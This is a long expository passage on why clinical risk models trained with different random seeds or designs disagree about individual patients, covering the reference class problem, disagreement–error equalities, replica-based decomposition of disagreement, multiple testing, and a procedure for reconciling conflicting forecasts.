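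A single fit is sometimes enough to show that models differ systematically. The forest in the thrombosis study averaged 1,000 trees, and once the data and settings are fixed, each tree is an independent random draw. A predicted risk of 3% from 1,000 votes has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A new seed would therefore hardly change the forest's prediction for patient 1142, and the 33-point gap from the logistic regression must come from the method or its settings. The gap Li and colleagues found is also hard to attribute to chance, because the neural network's range stayed below QRISK3's across many fits.

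The COVID-19 and tuning studies are weaker evidence because they didn't compare replicas of the same model. An R² of 0.56 between a forest and LightGBM would be strong evidence of a systematic difference if two LightGBM replicas had an R² of 0.95 with each other, but much weaker evidence if the replicas' R² were 0.60. Similarly, one patient's predicted risk of colorectal cancer ranged from 1.5% to 51%, but nobody retrained the models with the same criterion and a new seed to see how much the risk would vary by chance.

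The kidney injury networks offer the clearest comparison. Between midnight and 6 am, the five SRU networks and the five UGRNN networks both averaged 34.7 on the original records. After both alterations, the SRU average fell to 32.5 and the UGRNN average to 33.4. Every SRU network lost more than every UGRNN network, and the same was true in the other three periods of the day. The seed affected how much each network relied on hospital routine, but the design also had an effect, which was consistent across the five seeds. These results compare overall scores on altered records, and D'Amour and colleagues do not report how far the two designs' average predictions differ for an individual patient.

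## The view that disagreement is expected because individual risk is not a fixed quantity

Some statisticians argue that a patient has no single true probability of an outcome, so good models need not converge on one. The explanations so far assume instead that models could get a patient's risk right with more data, more seeds or better methods. According to a separate argument from machine learning, replicas should disagree about as often as they make mistakes.

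### One patient, many groups

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, notes that the figure seems to come from the website of a genetics company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to treat this group figure as her own risk. She also belonged to many other groups, such as women of her age or women with her family history, each with its own rate of breast cancer. Choosing which group's rate to use for an individual is called the *reference class problem*.

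In the earlier invented example, one model used only age and another used only blood pressure. Suppose now that a hospital has records of 4,000 patients, and a new patient is old and has diabetes but normal blood pressure.

| Group to which the patient belongs | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 4,000 | 520 | 13% |
| Old | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Normal blood pressure | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
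| Old, normal blood pressure | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Old, normal blood pressure, diabetes | 200 | 60 | 30% |

As before, the age model predicts a 20% risk for this patient and the blood pressure model predicts 6%, although both are perfectly calibrated. A model that uses both inputs predicts 10%. Adding diabetes raises the prediction to 30%, higher than any of the others, so the extra detail has not brought the estimates closer to a single value.

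### Whether more detail would reveal a true risk

Using the most detailed group available may not give a patient a single true risk. The group shrinks with every added detail until only the patient is left, so nobody can observe whether the rate settles on a value. Dawid uses the term "deep" risk for the value it might reach given everything there is to know about a person, and doubts that it exists. The rate might also settle at 0 or 1, since even a coin toss might be predictable with enough information about the molecules of the coin, the thumb and the table. Dawid has some sympathy for the idea that probabilities stabilise at a more ordinary level of detail, but considers it vague even for coins and sees no justification for assuming it for a person's death.

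A patient's outcome does not reveal their individual risk. Imrey and Dawid (2015) point out in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks, and that outcomes cannot fully determine those individual risks. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, all 1,000 may have had a 10% risk, or 100 may have been certain to die and 900 certain to survive.

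Scepticism about individual risk can go too far when it treats an unpredictable outcome as a sign that the probability is imprecise. Hart, Michie and Cooke, who study predictions of violence, use the example of a card game that the player wins unless the card is a diamond. They calculated that over 10,000 deals the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time, but gave a "margin of error" of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid rejects that second interval because a single deal can only be won or lost. The probability of winning is exactly 75% for each deal, even though the result is unpredictable.

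### Forecasts that use the same information

Dawid also considers the opposite approach, in which forecasters may give each individual any probability they like but must then pass tests against what happens. Overall calibration is a weak test. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain passes it but shows no skill. Dawid therefore requires calibration in every subset of cases that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

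If two forecasters use the same information and both pass all these tests, the difference between their forecasts must approach zero as the number of cases grows without limit. Individual risks are then almost fully determined, but only relative to the information used. A forecaster with more information can give different risks, but these average out to the risks given by a forecaster with less. In the table, old patients with normal blood pressure have a 30% risk if they have diabetes and a 5% risk if they don't, and the average across the 1,000 patients is 10%.

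The result does not determine any one patient's risk, because a forecaster could change the predictions for a limited number of people and still pass in the long run. No general method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass, either. Dawid says that nobody should judge forecasts by their closeness to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!" Dawid still thinks that a forecaster should give a personal probability based on everything known about the case, and that others can trust it to the extent that the forecaster's past probabilities have matched outcomes.

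Dawid's result also shows why the reference class problem cannot explain seed noise. Replicas receive identical inputs for every patient, so they use the same information. If two replicas continued to disagree over an unlimited number of patients, at least one would be miscalibrated in some group that the inputs define, and a developer could in principle use outcomes to find out which. The "correct" risk used earlier to analyse Brier scores was the frequency of the outcome among patients with the same recorded inputs. This frequency is a property of a group, so a developer can try to estimate it without believing in individual risks.

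A defender of the philosophical view could reply that almost no two patients have identical health records, so a network has to generalise from similar patients, and replicas may differ in which similarities they use. The kidney injury networks weighted the time of a blood test differently depending on the seed. In that sense the seed partly determines the reference class. But this is a weak defence of the resulting disagreement, because the seed is an arbitrary number, whereas a doctor can give reasons for comparing a patient with others of the same age.

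### Ovarian cancer models from 594 reasonable procedures

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* also holds that truly individual risks do not exist, and measures how much predictions vary when developers make different defensible choices. The team began with a logistic regression that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant from six predictors, including age, the size of the tumour and a blood marker called CA125. They then varied three things:

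- the modelling method, in 33 ways, including random forests and boosted trees
- the definitions of tumour size and solid tissue and the handling of missing values, in 6 ways
- the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö)

This gave 594 procedures. The team applied each to 100 random training samples, which produced 59,400 models, and repeated this for three sample sizes. To have enough training data, they generated synthetic patients that resembled the real ones. Every model then predicted risks for the same 100 real patients from Leuven.

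The table compares the spread from resampling alone with the spread across all the models. The first two results columns give the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks, averaged over patients. The last two give the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was at least 10%, a common threshold for this decision.

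| Training patients | Range, one procedure | Range, all procedures | Minority decisions, one procedure | Minority decisions, all procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the disagreement between models built by the same procedure but hardly reduced the disagreement between models built by different procedures. The mean AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, whether the models came from one procedure or from all of them.

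These results support the reference class argument less directly than they seem to. The experiment used the same six candidate predictors throughout, so it did not test the kind of disagreement in the hospital example. The choice of hospital is a true reference class problem, since a patient in Leuven could be compared with past patients there or with a wider group. But differences in method and in the handling of missing values are systematic, and some methods may simply be worse. With 10,000 training patients, the AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models would have been useless for deciding on treatment. A developer would have rejected those models, so the 39-point range overstates the disagreement between near-equal ones. However, varying the predictors as well would probably have produced more disagreement.

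The paper argues that a model can still be worth using, because its benefit to patients as a whole does not depend on each patient having a true risk. It accepts that two equally useful models may recommend opposite treatments for the same person, and concludes that predictions should inform decisions but not dictate them. This is a good reason to use a model despite disagreement, but it does not help a clinician choose between two conflicting predictions.

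### Why replicas might disagree as often as they err

The argument from machine learning concerns yes-or-no predictions. If two replicas are each wrong about 10% of patients, they never disagree when they make the same mistakes, and they disagree about 20% of patients when their mistakes do not overlap. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate data sets disagree about as often as one of them errs, which would be about 10% of patients in this example. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this is also roughly true of replicas, which share their training data. They call the pattern the *Generalization Disagreement Equality*, where generalization means performance on new cases.

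Their experiments used images. In one, networks that differed only in their starting weights misclassified 33.7% of test images on average and disagreed on 30.7%. Networks that differed only in the order of the data misclassified 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2%. The image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained also disagreed about as often as they made errors, with an error rate of about 10% and disagreement on 10.7% of images.

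Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality follows if the replicas' votes are calibrated. For a given patient, let q be the share of all possible replicas that predict the outcome. Two replicas picked at random disagree if the first predicts the outcome and the second does not, or the reverse, so the probability that they disagree is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Now take all patients with the same q. If the votes are calibrated, a share q of these patients have the outcome. A random replica is wrong about each of them with probability 1 − q. The remaining share, 1 − q, do not have the outcome, and the replica is wrong about each of them with probability q. Its expected error rate is therefore

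q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is the same as the rate of disagreement. Since this is true at every value of q, it is also true for all patients together.

For example, suppose that 30% of replicas predict death for each of 100 patients, and that 30 of the patients die. On average, a replica will wrongly predict survival for 21 of the 30 who die and death for 21 of the 70 who survive, making 42 errors. Two replicas will also disagree about 42 patients on average. These rates match across the group but not for individual patients, since the probability of disagreement is 42% for everyone, while the probability of an error is 70% for those who die and 30% for those who survive.

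If the votes are calibrated, frequent disagreement is to be expected when an outcome is hard to predict, and it does not mean that something went wrong in training.

### Whether the variation is inevitable and harmless

Jordan (2023) goes further in *Calibrated Chaos*, arguing that variation between runs is both inevitable and harmless. The paper draws on about 350,000 trained networks. It is the first version of the study mentioned earlier, which found that the errors of repeated runs are nearly independent across test examples.

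The argument that disagreement between runs is inevitable rests on experiments which found that the votes of repeated runs are roughly calibrated, meaning that an outcome predicted by 70% of runs occurs about 70% of the time. If every run made the same predictions, every vote would be unanimous, and the votes would be overconfident unless the network was never wrong, so the runs must vary.

The same reasoning predicts how much test scores vary. As explained earlier, the variance of a run's correctness on one case is on average half the disagreement rate. If the votes are calibrated, that is also half the error rate, so with independent errors across n test patients the variance of the overall error rate is

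(error rate) / 2n.

With an error rate of 10% and 2,000 test patients, the standard deviation is √(0.1/4,000), or 0.5 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on many two-class tasks made from one set of images, and it predicted the observed variation very closely.

The variation between runs is inevitable only if the votes have to be calibrated, and for clinical models they do not. A clinical model usually gives a probability, which can be calibrated even if every run gives the same one. For example, a logistic regression fitted with a deterministic solver gives the same probabilities every time, and Shkolnikov's method produced identical networks on every run. The amount of variation also depends on how developers train a network. Jordan reduced a classifier's accuracy to about 87.5% in two ways, by removing 80% of the training images or by not randomly altering the images during training.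 The second produced more than 3.5 times as much variance between runs as the first. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found that the effect of a tiny change to a network's weights diminishes rapidly as training proceeds.

Jordan uses "harmless" to mean that the runs are about equally good on average. The accuracy of fully trained networks had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points on the test set, but Jordan estimates that it would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. A seed's high score on one test set is therefore mostly luck. When Jordan split the test set in two, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. A developer gains almost nothing by training the network many times and keeping the run with the best score.

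Even average performance is not always stable. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a large language model, on 3,668 pairs of sentences, the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version. Developers who fine-tune large networks on small clinical data sets may have the same problem.

Stable average performance does not guarantee stable predictions for individual patients. Jordan describes a test image that 36.2% of 60,000 training runs classified correctly. The runs had almost the same overall accuracy, but whether a run was right about this image depended on the random seed. If the image were a patient's scan, the seed could determine the diagnosis. Similarly, if a patient's risk is close to a decision threshold, the seed could determine whether the model puts it above or below the threshold.

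### Where the equality breaks down

Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers could use disagreement to estimate a network's error rate without knowing any outcomes. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular. The estimate is reliable only if the votes are calibrated for the cases being assessed, and checking calibration requires outcomes, which a developer could use to calculate the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they think developers can probably assume calibration when new cases resemble the training data.

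Kirsch and Gal found reasons to doubt that assumption. They trained 25 networks on one collection of images and measured calibration while gradually including images on which the networks disagreed more. Calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even for images from the same source as the training data, and was worse overall for images from another source. The error rate still rose almost in line with disagreement, so the link between the two seems to be real, but calibration does not fully explain it.

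They also show that the equality does not isolate disagreement between models. Their simpler version of the proof works for a single model that gives probabilities. Suppose that one calibrated network gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death, and someone turns each risk into a yes-or-no prediction by a random draw. On average, two sets of draws will disagree about 42 patients, and each set will contain 42 errors. Because there is only one network, all of this disagreement comes from uncertainty about the outcome. A developer therefore cannot use the equality to work out how much of the uncertainty about a patient is seed noise.

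Clinical decision thresholds can also make the replicas' votes miscalibrated even when their predicted risks are calibrated. Suppose that every replica gives 100 patients a risk of 15%, that 15 of them have the outcome, and that the threshold is 10%. Every replica flags all 100 patients, so the replicas never disagree, but 85 of the patients do not have the outcome. The predicted risks match the observed rate, but the votes do not, because 100% of replicas predict an outcome that only 15% of patients have. The equality also ignores differences between predicted risks on the same side of a threshold, such as 12% and 40%.

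Calibration can also fail when a model is used on new kinds of patients. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches after training them on only one of these. For pre-trained networks, the equality held approximately in all but three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on photographs and estimated that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. He describes this as a caveat to the claim that the variation is harmless. In a clinical parallel, replicas of the kidney injury network scored almost the same on the original records, but their scores fell by different amounts on the altered ones.

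## How to tell systematic disagreement from seed noise

When two clinical models of different design predict different risks for the same patient, part of the gap may come from the designs and part from the random seeds used in training. Most studies that compare designs train each model only once, so they can't separate the two. Training several replicas of each model that differ only in their seed solves this problem, because it shows how much the seed alone changes a patient's predicted risk.

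### Training and comparing replicas

The comparison of two designs, A and B, takes four steps:

1. Train several replicas of each design on the same patients, changing every source of randomness from one replica to the next.
2. Check that the two designs have similar overall scores on the same test patients.
3. Recalibrate every replica in the same way, using patients from neither the training set nor the test set.
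4. Measure how much two replicas of A disagree, how much two replicas of B disagree, and how much a replica of A disagrees with a replica of B.

Replicas that share some of their randomness understate seed noise, as when developers fine-tune them all from one set of pre-trained weights. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, trained 50 copies each of five sizes of the language model BERT. Copies with the same pre-trained weights but different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 7–9% of test cases, and copies with different pre-training seeds disagreed on 10–11%. Few hospitals could afford to repeat the pre-training. They can treat the pre-trained weights as part of the design, but then the comparison doesn't measure how the predictions would change with other weights.

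An average score over seeds is uncertain both because there are few seeds and because there are few test patients. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which presents a set of reproductions of BERT, also provides the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that resamples seeds and test cases together. It has a paired form for models that start from the same pre-trained copy and an unpaired form for models whose seeds are unrelated. Most comparisons of clinical designs are unpaired, because the same seed number produces unrelated random draws in, for example, a recurrent network and a boosted-tree model.

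Recalibration usually means fitting a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the model's predictions, then using its output as the new predicted risk. This removes disagreements that arise only because one design predicts too many events or makes its predictions too extreme. Measuring disagreement before and after recalibration shows how much of it came from these calibration errors.

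### Splitting the squared disagreement

Let D(A,B) be the mean squared difference between the predictions of two independently trained models, one of each design. For a single patient, suppose that design A's predicted risks have mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A across seeds, and design B's have mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B. The difference between one prediction from each design has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². A mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, so

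D(A,B) = (μ_A − μ_B)² + σ_A² + σ_B².

Two replicas of the same design have the same mean, which leaves only the noise:

D(A,A) = 2σ_A² and D(B,B) = 2σ_B².

Subtracting the average of these two from D(A,B) isolates the systematic part:

D(A,B) − [D(A,A) + D(B,B)]/2 = (μ_A − μ_B)².

The same subtraction works for a whole test set, with each D averaged over patients.

In an invented example, a patient's predicted risk averages 0.32 across seeds under design A (standard deviation 0.08) and 0.18 under design B (standard deviation 0.06).

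| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D(A,A) | 2 × 0.08² | 0.0128 |
| D(B,B) | 2 × 0.06² | 0.0072 |
| D(A,B) | 0.14² + 0.08² + 0.06² | 0.0296 |
| Systematic part | 0.0296 − 0.0100 | 0.0196 |
| Systematic share | 0.0196 / 0.0296 | 66% |

A developer with one network of each design could not have told this disagreement from seed noise. The difference between two single predictions has a standard deviation of √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10, so a gap of 14 points is only 1.4 standard deviations. Two designs with the same average would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With ten replicas of each design, the standard error of the gap between the averages is 0.10/√10, or 0.032, so a 14-point gap is 4.4 standard errors.

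Detecting a smaller gap takes many more replicas. Each design needs 4(σ_A² + σ_B²)/g² replicas for the gap g to be twice its standard error. For this patient, that is 16 replicas per design for a gap of 5 points and 100 for a gap of 2 points.

Squaring the gap between the two averages overstates the systematic part, because the averages still contain seed noise. With ten replicas of each design, the expected excess is 0.01/10 = 0.001; with two, it is 0.005, a quarter of the true value. Calculating D(A,A) and D(B,B) from pairs of distinct replicas, and D(A,B) from all pairs with one replica of each design, removes the excess. The estimate for one patient can then be negative. A developer should keep negative values when averaging over patients, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upward again.

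Two replicas of each design are enough to estimate roughly what share of the disagreement across a whole test set is systematic. They give one pair within each design and four pairs across designs, and averaging over thousands of patients removes much of the noise. But *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports that disagreement between medical image models is concentrated on particular cases, so an overall systematic share of 10% may include a few patients for whom it is 90%.

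*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) applies a related measure to eight image classifiers from three families of network. For each image, it divides the disagreement between families by the disagreement within them, and treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that architecture is the main cause. This takes less compute than training replicas, but the ratio is harder to interpret because the members of a family differ in size as well as in seed. The average of two or three models also still contains noise, so the ratio would be above zero even if the families did not differ.

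### Testing many patients

Judging the gap by its 4.4 standard errors assumes that the predictions have a roughly bell-shaped spread. A *permutation test* avoids that assumption. If design made no difference, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, so the developer divides the patient's 20 predicted risks into two groups of ten in all 184,756 possible ways. The p-value is the proportion of divisions in which the gap between the group averages is at least as large as the real one. If every A replica gave the patient a higher risk than every B replica, only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped would have so large a gap, and the p-value would be 2/184,756, or about 0.00001.

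The number of replicas limits how small the p-value can be. With three replicas of each design, there are only 20 ways to divide the six into two equal groups, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10 however far apart the designs are. Five of each can be divided in 252 ways, which lowers the minimum to 0.008.

That floor on the p-value becomes a problem when a developer tests every patient. Among 10,000 patients for whom the designs did not differ, a test at the 5% level would flag about 500. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so it would require a p-value of 0.000005. Ten replicas of each design can't produce a p-value that small, so the corrected test could not flag any patient.

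The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged patients, rather than the chance of any false finding. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/10,000, and flags the patients with the k smallest p-values. With ten replicas of each design, it flags patients whose predictions separate completely as long as there are at least three of them. With five replicas of each, there would have to be nearly 1,600.

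If the aim is only to learn whether the designs differ at all, one overall test is enough. The developer repeatedly shuffles whole networks between the two groups, keeping each network's predictions for all patients together, and recalculates the systematic part for the entire test set after each shuffle. This yields a single p-value that needs no correction for multiple testing. The shuffling also accounts for the dependence between the separate tests, which arises because the same 20 networks made every patient's predictions.

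Zhong and colleagues used a similar shuffle to estimate whether, and on how many cases, larger language models do worse than smaller ones despite being better overall. In a direct comparison of single models, the largest BERT was wrong and the second largest right on 4.5% of cases. That difference could be noise, because two copies of the second largest disagreed with each other on about 8%. So they formed two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones, and treated any difference between the groups as noise.

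The largest models' accuracy was at least 40 percentage points lower than the smallest models' on 4.2% of cases. In the mixed groups, a drop of that size occurred on 0.3%. Subtracting the second figure from the first suggests that the largest models are worse on at least 3.9% of cases, although their overall accuracy is 10 points higher. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to the same data, found 1.9%. With only two pre-training seeds per size, that procedure found no such cases, while subtraction still found 1.9%. Subtraction estimates only how many cases differ, so a hospital could use it to judge the scale of a problem but would need more replicas to identify the patients affected.

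A comparison based on one seed can show a loss where the average over several seeds shows a gain. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning improved networks that read recordings of the brain's electrical activity, across 30 pairings of a network and a benchmark. One pairing showed a loss of 0.060 with a single seed but an average gain of 0.059 over five, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Of the 30 average gains, 23 were positive, but only five results remained statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These are overall scores, which vary less with the seed than predictions for individual patients do.

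### Whether the difference survives new training patients

Two designs can disagree consistently across seeds mostly because of chance patterns in their shared training data. Suppose that, by chance, several young patients on a rare drug died in that data. A flexible network may learn this pattern, and a logistic regression may ignore it. Every replica of the network is trained on the same deaths, so the gap between the designs will appear with every seed, although it might vanish if the developer trained both on other patients.

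Seed noise and sampling variation correspond roughly to what *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) calls *procedural variability* and *data variability*. Replicas measure only procedural variability. In an experiment on taxi data, *Position* (2025) found that the spread across replicas matched the procedural part of the variance in predictions but captured little of the part due to the data.

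To account for both seed noise and chance variation in the training sample, a developer can combine repeated training under different seeds with bootstrap resampling, which statisticians use to check a single model's stability. The developer trains both designs on each resampled data set with several seeds, averages each design's predictions over the seeds, and records the gap between the designs for each patient. Because both designs use the same resampled patients, chance features of a sample that affect both alike cancel out of the gap.

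Suppose the developer draws 50 samples and trains five replicas of each design on each sample, for 500 models in all. For the patient in the example, the gap averages 14 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points across samples. Part of that spread is seed noise, which gives an average of five pairs a variance of 0.10²/5 = 0.0020. Subtracting this from the total variance of 0.06² = 0.0036 leaves 0.0016, so the choice of training patients contributes a standard deviation of 4 points. The average gap is 3.5 times that, so design A would give this patient the higher risk in nearly every sample. If the choice of training patients had contributed a standard deviation of 15 points instead, the 14-point gap would reflect this particular training set more than the designs.

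### Miller and Blume's retraining experiments

Miller and Blume measured how much each model design's predictions change when it is retrained. They trained every model 100 times under each of two conditions and predicted risks for the same 10,000 test patients. In one condition, each run used a new sample of training patients. In the other, all 100 runs used the same training patients and only the seed changed. They ran both conditions with 500 and with 5,000 training patients.

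Their first measure is the *empirical prediction interval width*, or ePIW. If P̂ᵢ is the set of 100 predicted risks for patient i, and Q is a quantile of that set, then

ePIWᵢ = Q₀.₉₇₅(P̂ᵢ) − Q₀.₀₂₅(P̂ᵢ),

which is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the patient's predictions.

The second is the *empirical decision flip rate*, or eDFR. It is the share of all pairs of runs that put the patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold:

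eDFRᵢ = [2 / (B(B − 1))] × (number of pairs of runs with different decisions),

where B is the number of runs. A hundred runs make 4,950 pairs. If a share q of the runs flag the patient, the flip rate is close to 2q(1 − q), so it peaks at about 0.5, when half the runs flag the patient and half do not.

Flip rates can be split into seed noise and systematic disagreement in the same way as squared differences. If seed noise follows a bell curve and the threshold is 25%, design A in the earlier example flags the patient in 81% of runs and design B in 12%. Two replicas of A then disagree 31% of the time, two replicas of B disagree 21% of the time, and a replica of A disagrees with a replica of B 73% of the time. Subtracting the average of the two same-design rates from the 73% leaves 47% as systematic disagreement, which is the square of the difference between the flagging rates.

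Miller and Blume began with simulated patients whose true risks they knew. Only three of the five predictors affected the outcome. The table gives the average width, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, whose predictions were among the least stable.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | New patients, n = 500 | New seed, n = 500 | New patients, n = 5,000 | New seed, n = 5,000 |
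|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 6 | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic solver | 6 | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression with polynomial terms | 21 | 40.7 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 281 | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

In Miller and Blume's neural networks trained on 500 patients, changing only the seed causes much less instability than resampling the training data. For patients near 45% risk, the two-layer network's width is 13.7 points when only the seed changes and 49.1 when the training patients change, a ratio of 0.28. Variance scales with the square of the width, so the seed noise has only about 8% of the variance that resampling produces. Across both networks and all levels of true risk, the ratio at 500 patients runs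 from 0.10 to 0.28. These figures do not support Miller and Blume's conclusion that the two sources of instability are "comparable in magnitude" for the neural networks.

The claim is more defensible at 5,000 patients. Near 45% risk, the two-layer network's seed width is 9.3 points and its resampling width is 15.4, a ratio of 0.60. The ratio stays between 0.54 and 0.65 for both networks at every level of risk. In terms of variance, the two-layer network's seed noise near 45% risk is still only 36% of the resampling figure. The ratio rose because ten times as much data cut the resampling width by more than two thirds but the seed width by only one third. If this continued in larger data sets, seed noise would become the larger problem, but two sample sizes from one simulation can't establish such a trend.

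Flip rates follow a similar pattern. For the same patients, the two-layer network's decisions differed in 39.8% of pairs of runs when the training patients changed and in 6.2% when only the seed did. With 5,000 training patients, the rates were 15.5% and 6.9%. The decision threshold was about 53%, and almost no decisions flipped for patients with a true risk below 30% or above 80%. The seed-only results come from one fixed training set of each size, and another set could have moved the networks' average predictions closer to the threshold or further from it.

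The stochastic logistic regression was the only model with seed noise comparable to the effect of resampling, at 10.5 and 11.4 points respectively with 5,000 patients. Its seed noise was also higher than that of both neural networks. This conflicts with Miller and Blume's conclusion that logistic regression is consistently more stable than a neural network, but fits the earlier explanation that some seed noise comes from unfinished optimisation. Flexibility also matters within regression, since logistic regression with polynomial terms was slightly less stable than the one-layer network when the training patients changed.

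A stability comparison also applies to near-equal models only if their overall scores match. With 500 new patients per run, Miller and Blume's deterministic logistic regression had a mean log-loss of 0.523 over 100 runs, and their two-layer network had 0.536. They call the models "practically indistinguishable", but the scores varied so little from run to run that this difference is about 18 standard errors. The network's instability probably caused the difference, since predictions that swing by 49 points must often be far from the true risk. The results with 5,000 patients are better evidence that overall scores can hide instability, because the log-losses were almost the same (0.518 and 0.519) and the network's predictions still varied almost twice as much across samples (15.4 points against 8.1).

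In the GUSTO-I heart attack data, Miller and Blume compared a logistic regression with a two-layer network, using a threshold of 7%, about the overall death rate. The network's predictions again varied more in every condition. They varied most for high-risk patients, who were far above the threshold, and much of this variation therefore changed no decision. A patient whose predicted risk of death moves between 25% and 45% counts as high-risk in every run, though a doctor would explain the two prognoses very differently. Miller and Blume show the GUSTO-I widths only as curves, so readers cannot use these real patients to make the same check on the claim that seed noise is comparable to the variation from resampling.

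Jain and Bates measured uncertainty with mutual information and found nearly the opposite. The uncertainty due to resampling was 0.21 to 0.55 times the uncertainty due to seeds. The highest ratio came from the only medical task, in which networks trained on 900 photographs classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. These ratios may be a little high, because averaging over a handful of seeds leaves some seed noise in the resampling part. In the ImageNet experiment, which used four seeds per resampled data set, leftover noise alone would give a ratio of about 0.25, half of the 0.50 reported.

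Different resampling methods may explain much of the conflict. Miller and Blume used different patients in each run, while Jain and Bates kept every image in the training set and changed only the images' weights. A network flexible enough to fit all its training images closely may fit them whatever their weights, so Jain and Bates's design could understate the effect of new data. Neither result gives a general ratio that a developer could apply to another clinical model without retraining it.

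### Using outcomes to find the model in error

A reproducible difference does not show which design is right, since every replica of a design can repeat the same mistake. One patient's outcome can't decide the matter, but the outcomes of a group can. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, devised a procedure that uses the disagreement itself to choose the group. It needs patients with known outcomes whom neither model saw in training, a gap ε that counts as substantial, and a share α of patients on whom disagreement is tolerable. It then runs as follows:

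1. Find all patients whose two predicted risks differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of the total.
2. Divide them into those to whom the first model gives the higher risk and those to whom the second does.
3. In each group, compare the observed rate of the outcome with each model's average prediction. Select the model and group with the largest error, measured as the squared gap times the group's share of all patients.
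4. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in that group by the gap, so that their average equals the observed rate, and return to step 1.

The procedure works because the two models can't both be right about the group. Their average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one model misses the observed rate by ε/2 or more. If a model's average prediction misses that rate by Δ, shifting its predictions in the group by Δ to close the gap lowers its Brier score on those data by exactly mΔ², where m is the group's share of patients. Every round therefore improves one of the models, and since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the rounds must end.

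Suppose a hospital has 4,000 held-out patients, and model A's predicted risk exceeds model B's by more than 5 points for 400 of them. In this group, A predicts 30% on average and B predicts 17%. If A were right, about 120 of the 400 would have the outcome, with a standard deviation of at most about 9. Only 68 do, or 17%, which matches B's average. The shortfall of 52 is more than five standard deviations, so A overestimates risk in this group. The hospital lowers A's predictions for these patients by 13 points, and A's Brier score on the 4,000 falls by 0.10 × 0.13², or 0.0017.

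B passed the test, but its predictions for individual patients could still be wrong. If half of the 400 patients had a risk of 5% and the other half 29%, a model that gave all of them 17% would still match the observed rate. Correcting A also doesn't change how it ranks patients within the group, so the two models may still rank them differently.

Two replicas of one design should produce a different pattern. Suppose their predicted risks also average 30% and 17% in a group of 400 patients. The developer chose these patients because the first replica gave them the higher risk, so seed noise has mostly raised the first replica's predictions and lowered the second's. If the noise is roughly symmetrical and the model that averages all replicas is calibrated in this group, the observed rate should fall near the midpoint of 23.5%, or 94 patients. Both replicas' averages would then be off by about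 three standard errors, and correcting them to match the observed rate would move them closer together.

An observed rate close to one model's average suggests that the other model is systematically wrong. A rate midway between the two averages is less informative, because the models can also err by equal amounts in opposite directions.

The same selection effect distorts a comparison of designs when each is represented by a single network. The patients for whom network A predicts a higher risk than network B include some whose predictions A's seed happened to raise and B's seed happened to lower. Patient outcomes can still show that this particular network A's predictions are wrong, which is what matters to a hospital that has installed it. To judge the designs, a developer should average the predictions of several networks of each design, trained with different seeds, before looking for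 groups of patients on which the designs disagree.

Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. Large Rashomon sets can still exist because they contain only models of a chosen class, and the improved model usually lies outside that class. For example, a logistic regression whose predictions are lowered by 13 points for 400 patients is no longer a logistic regression.

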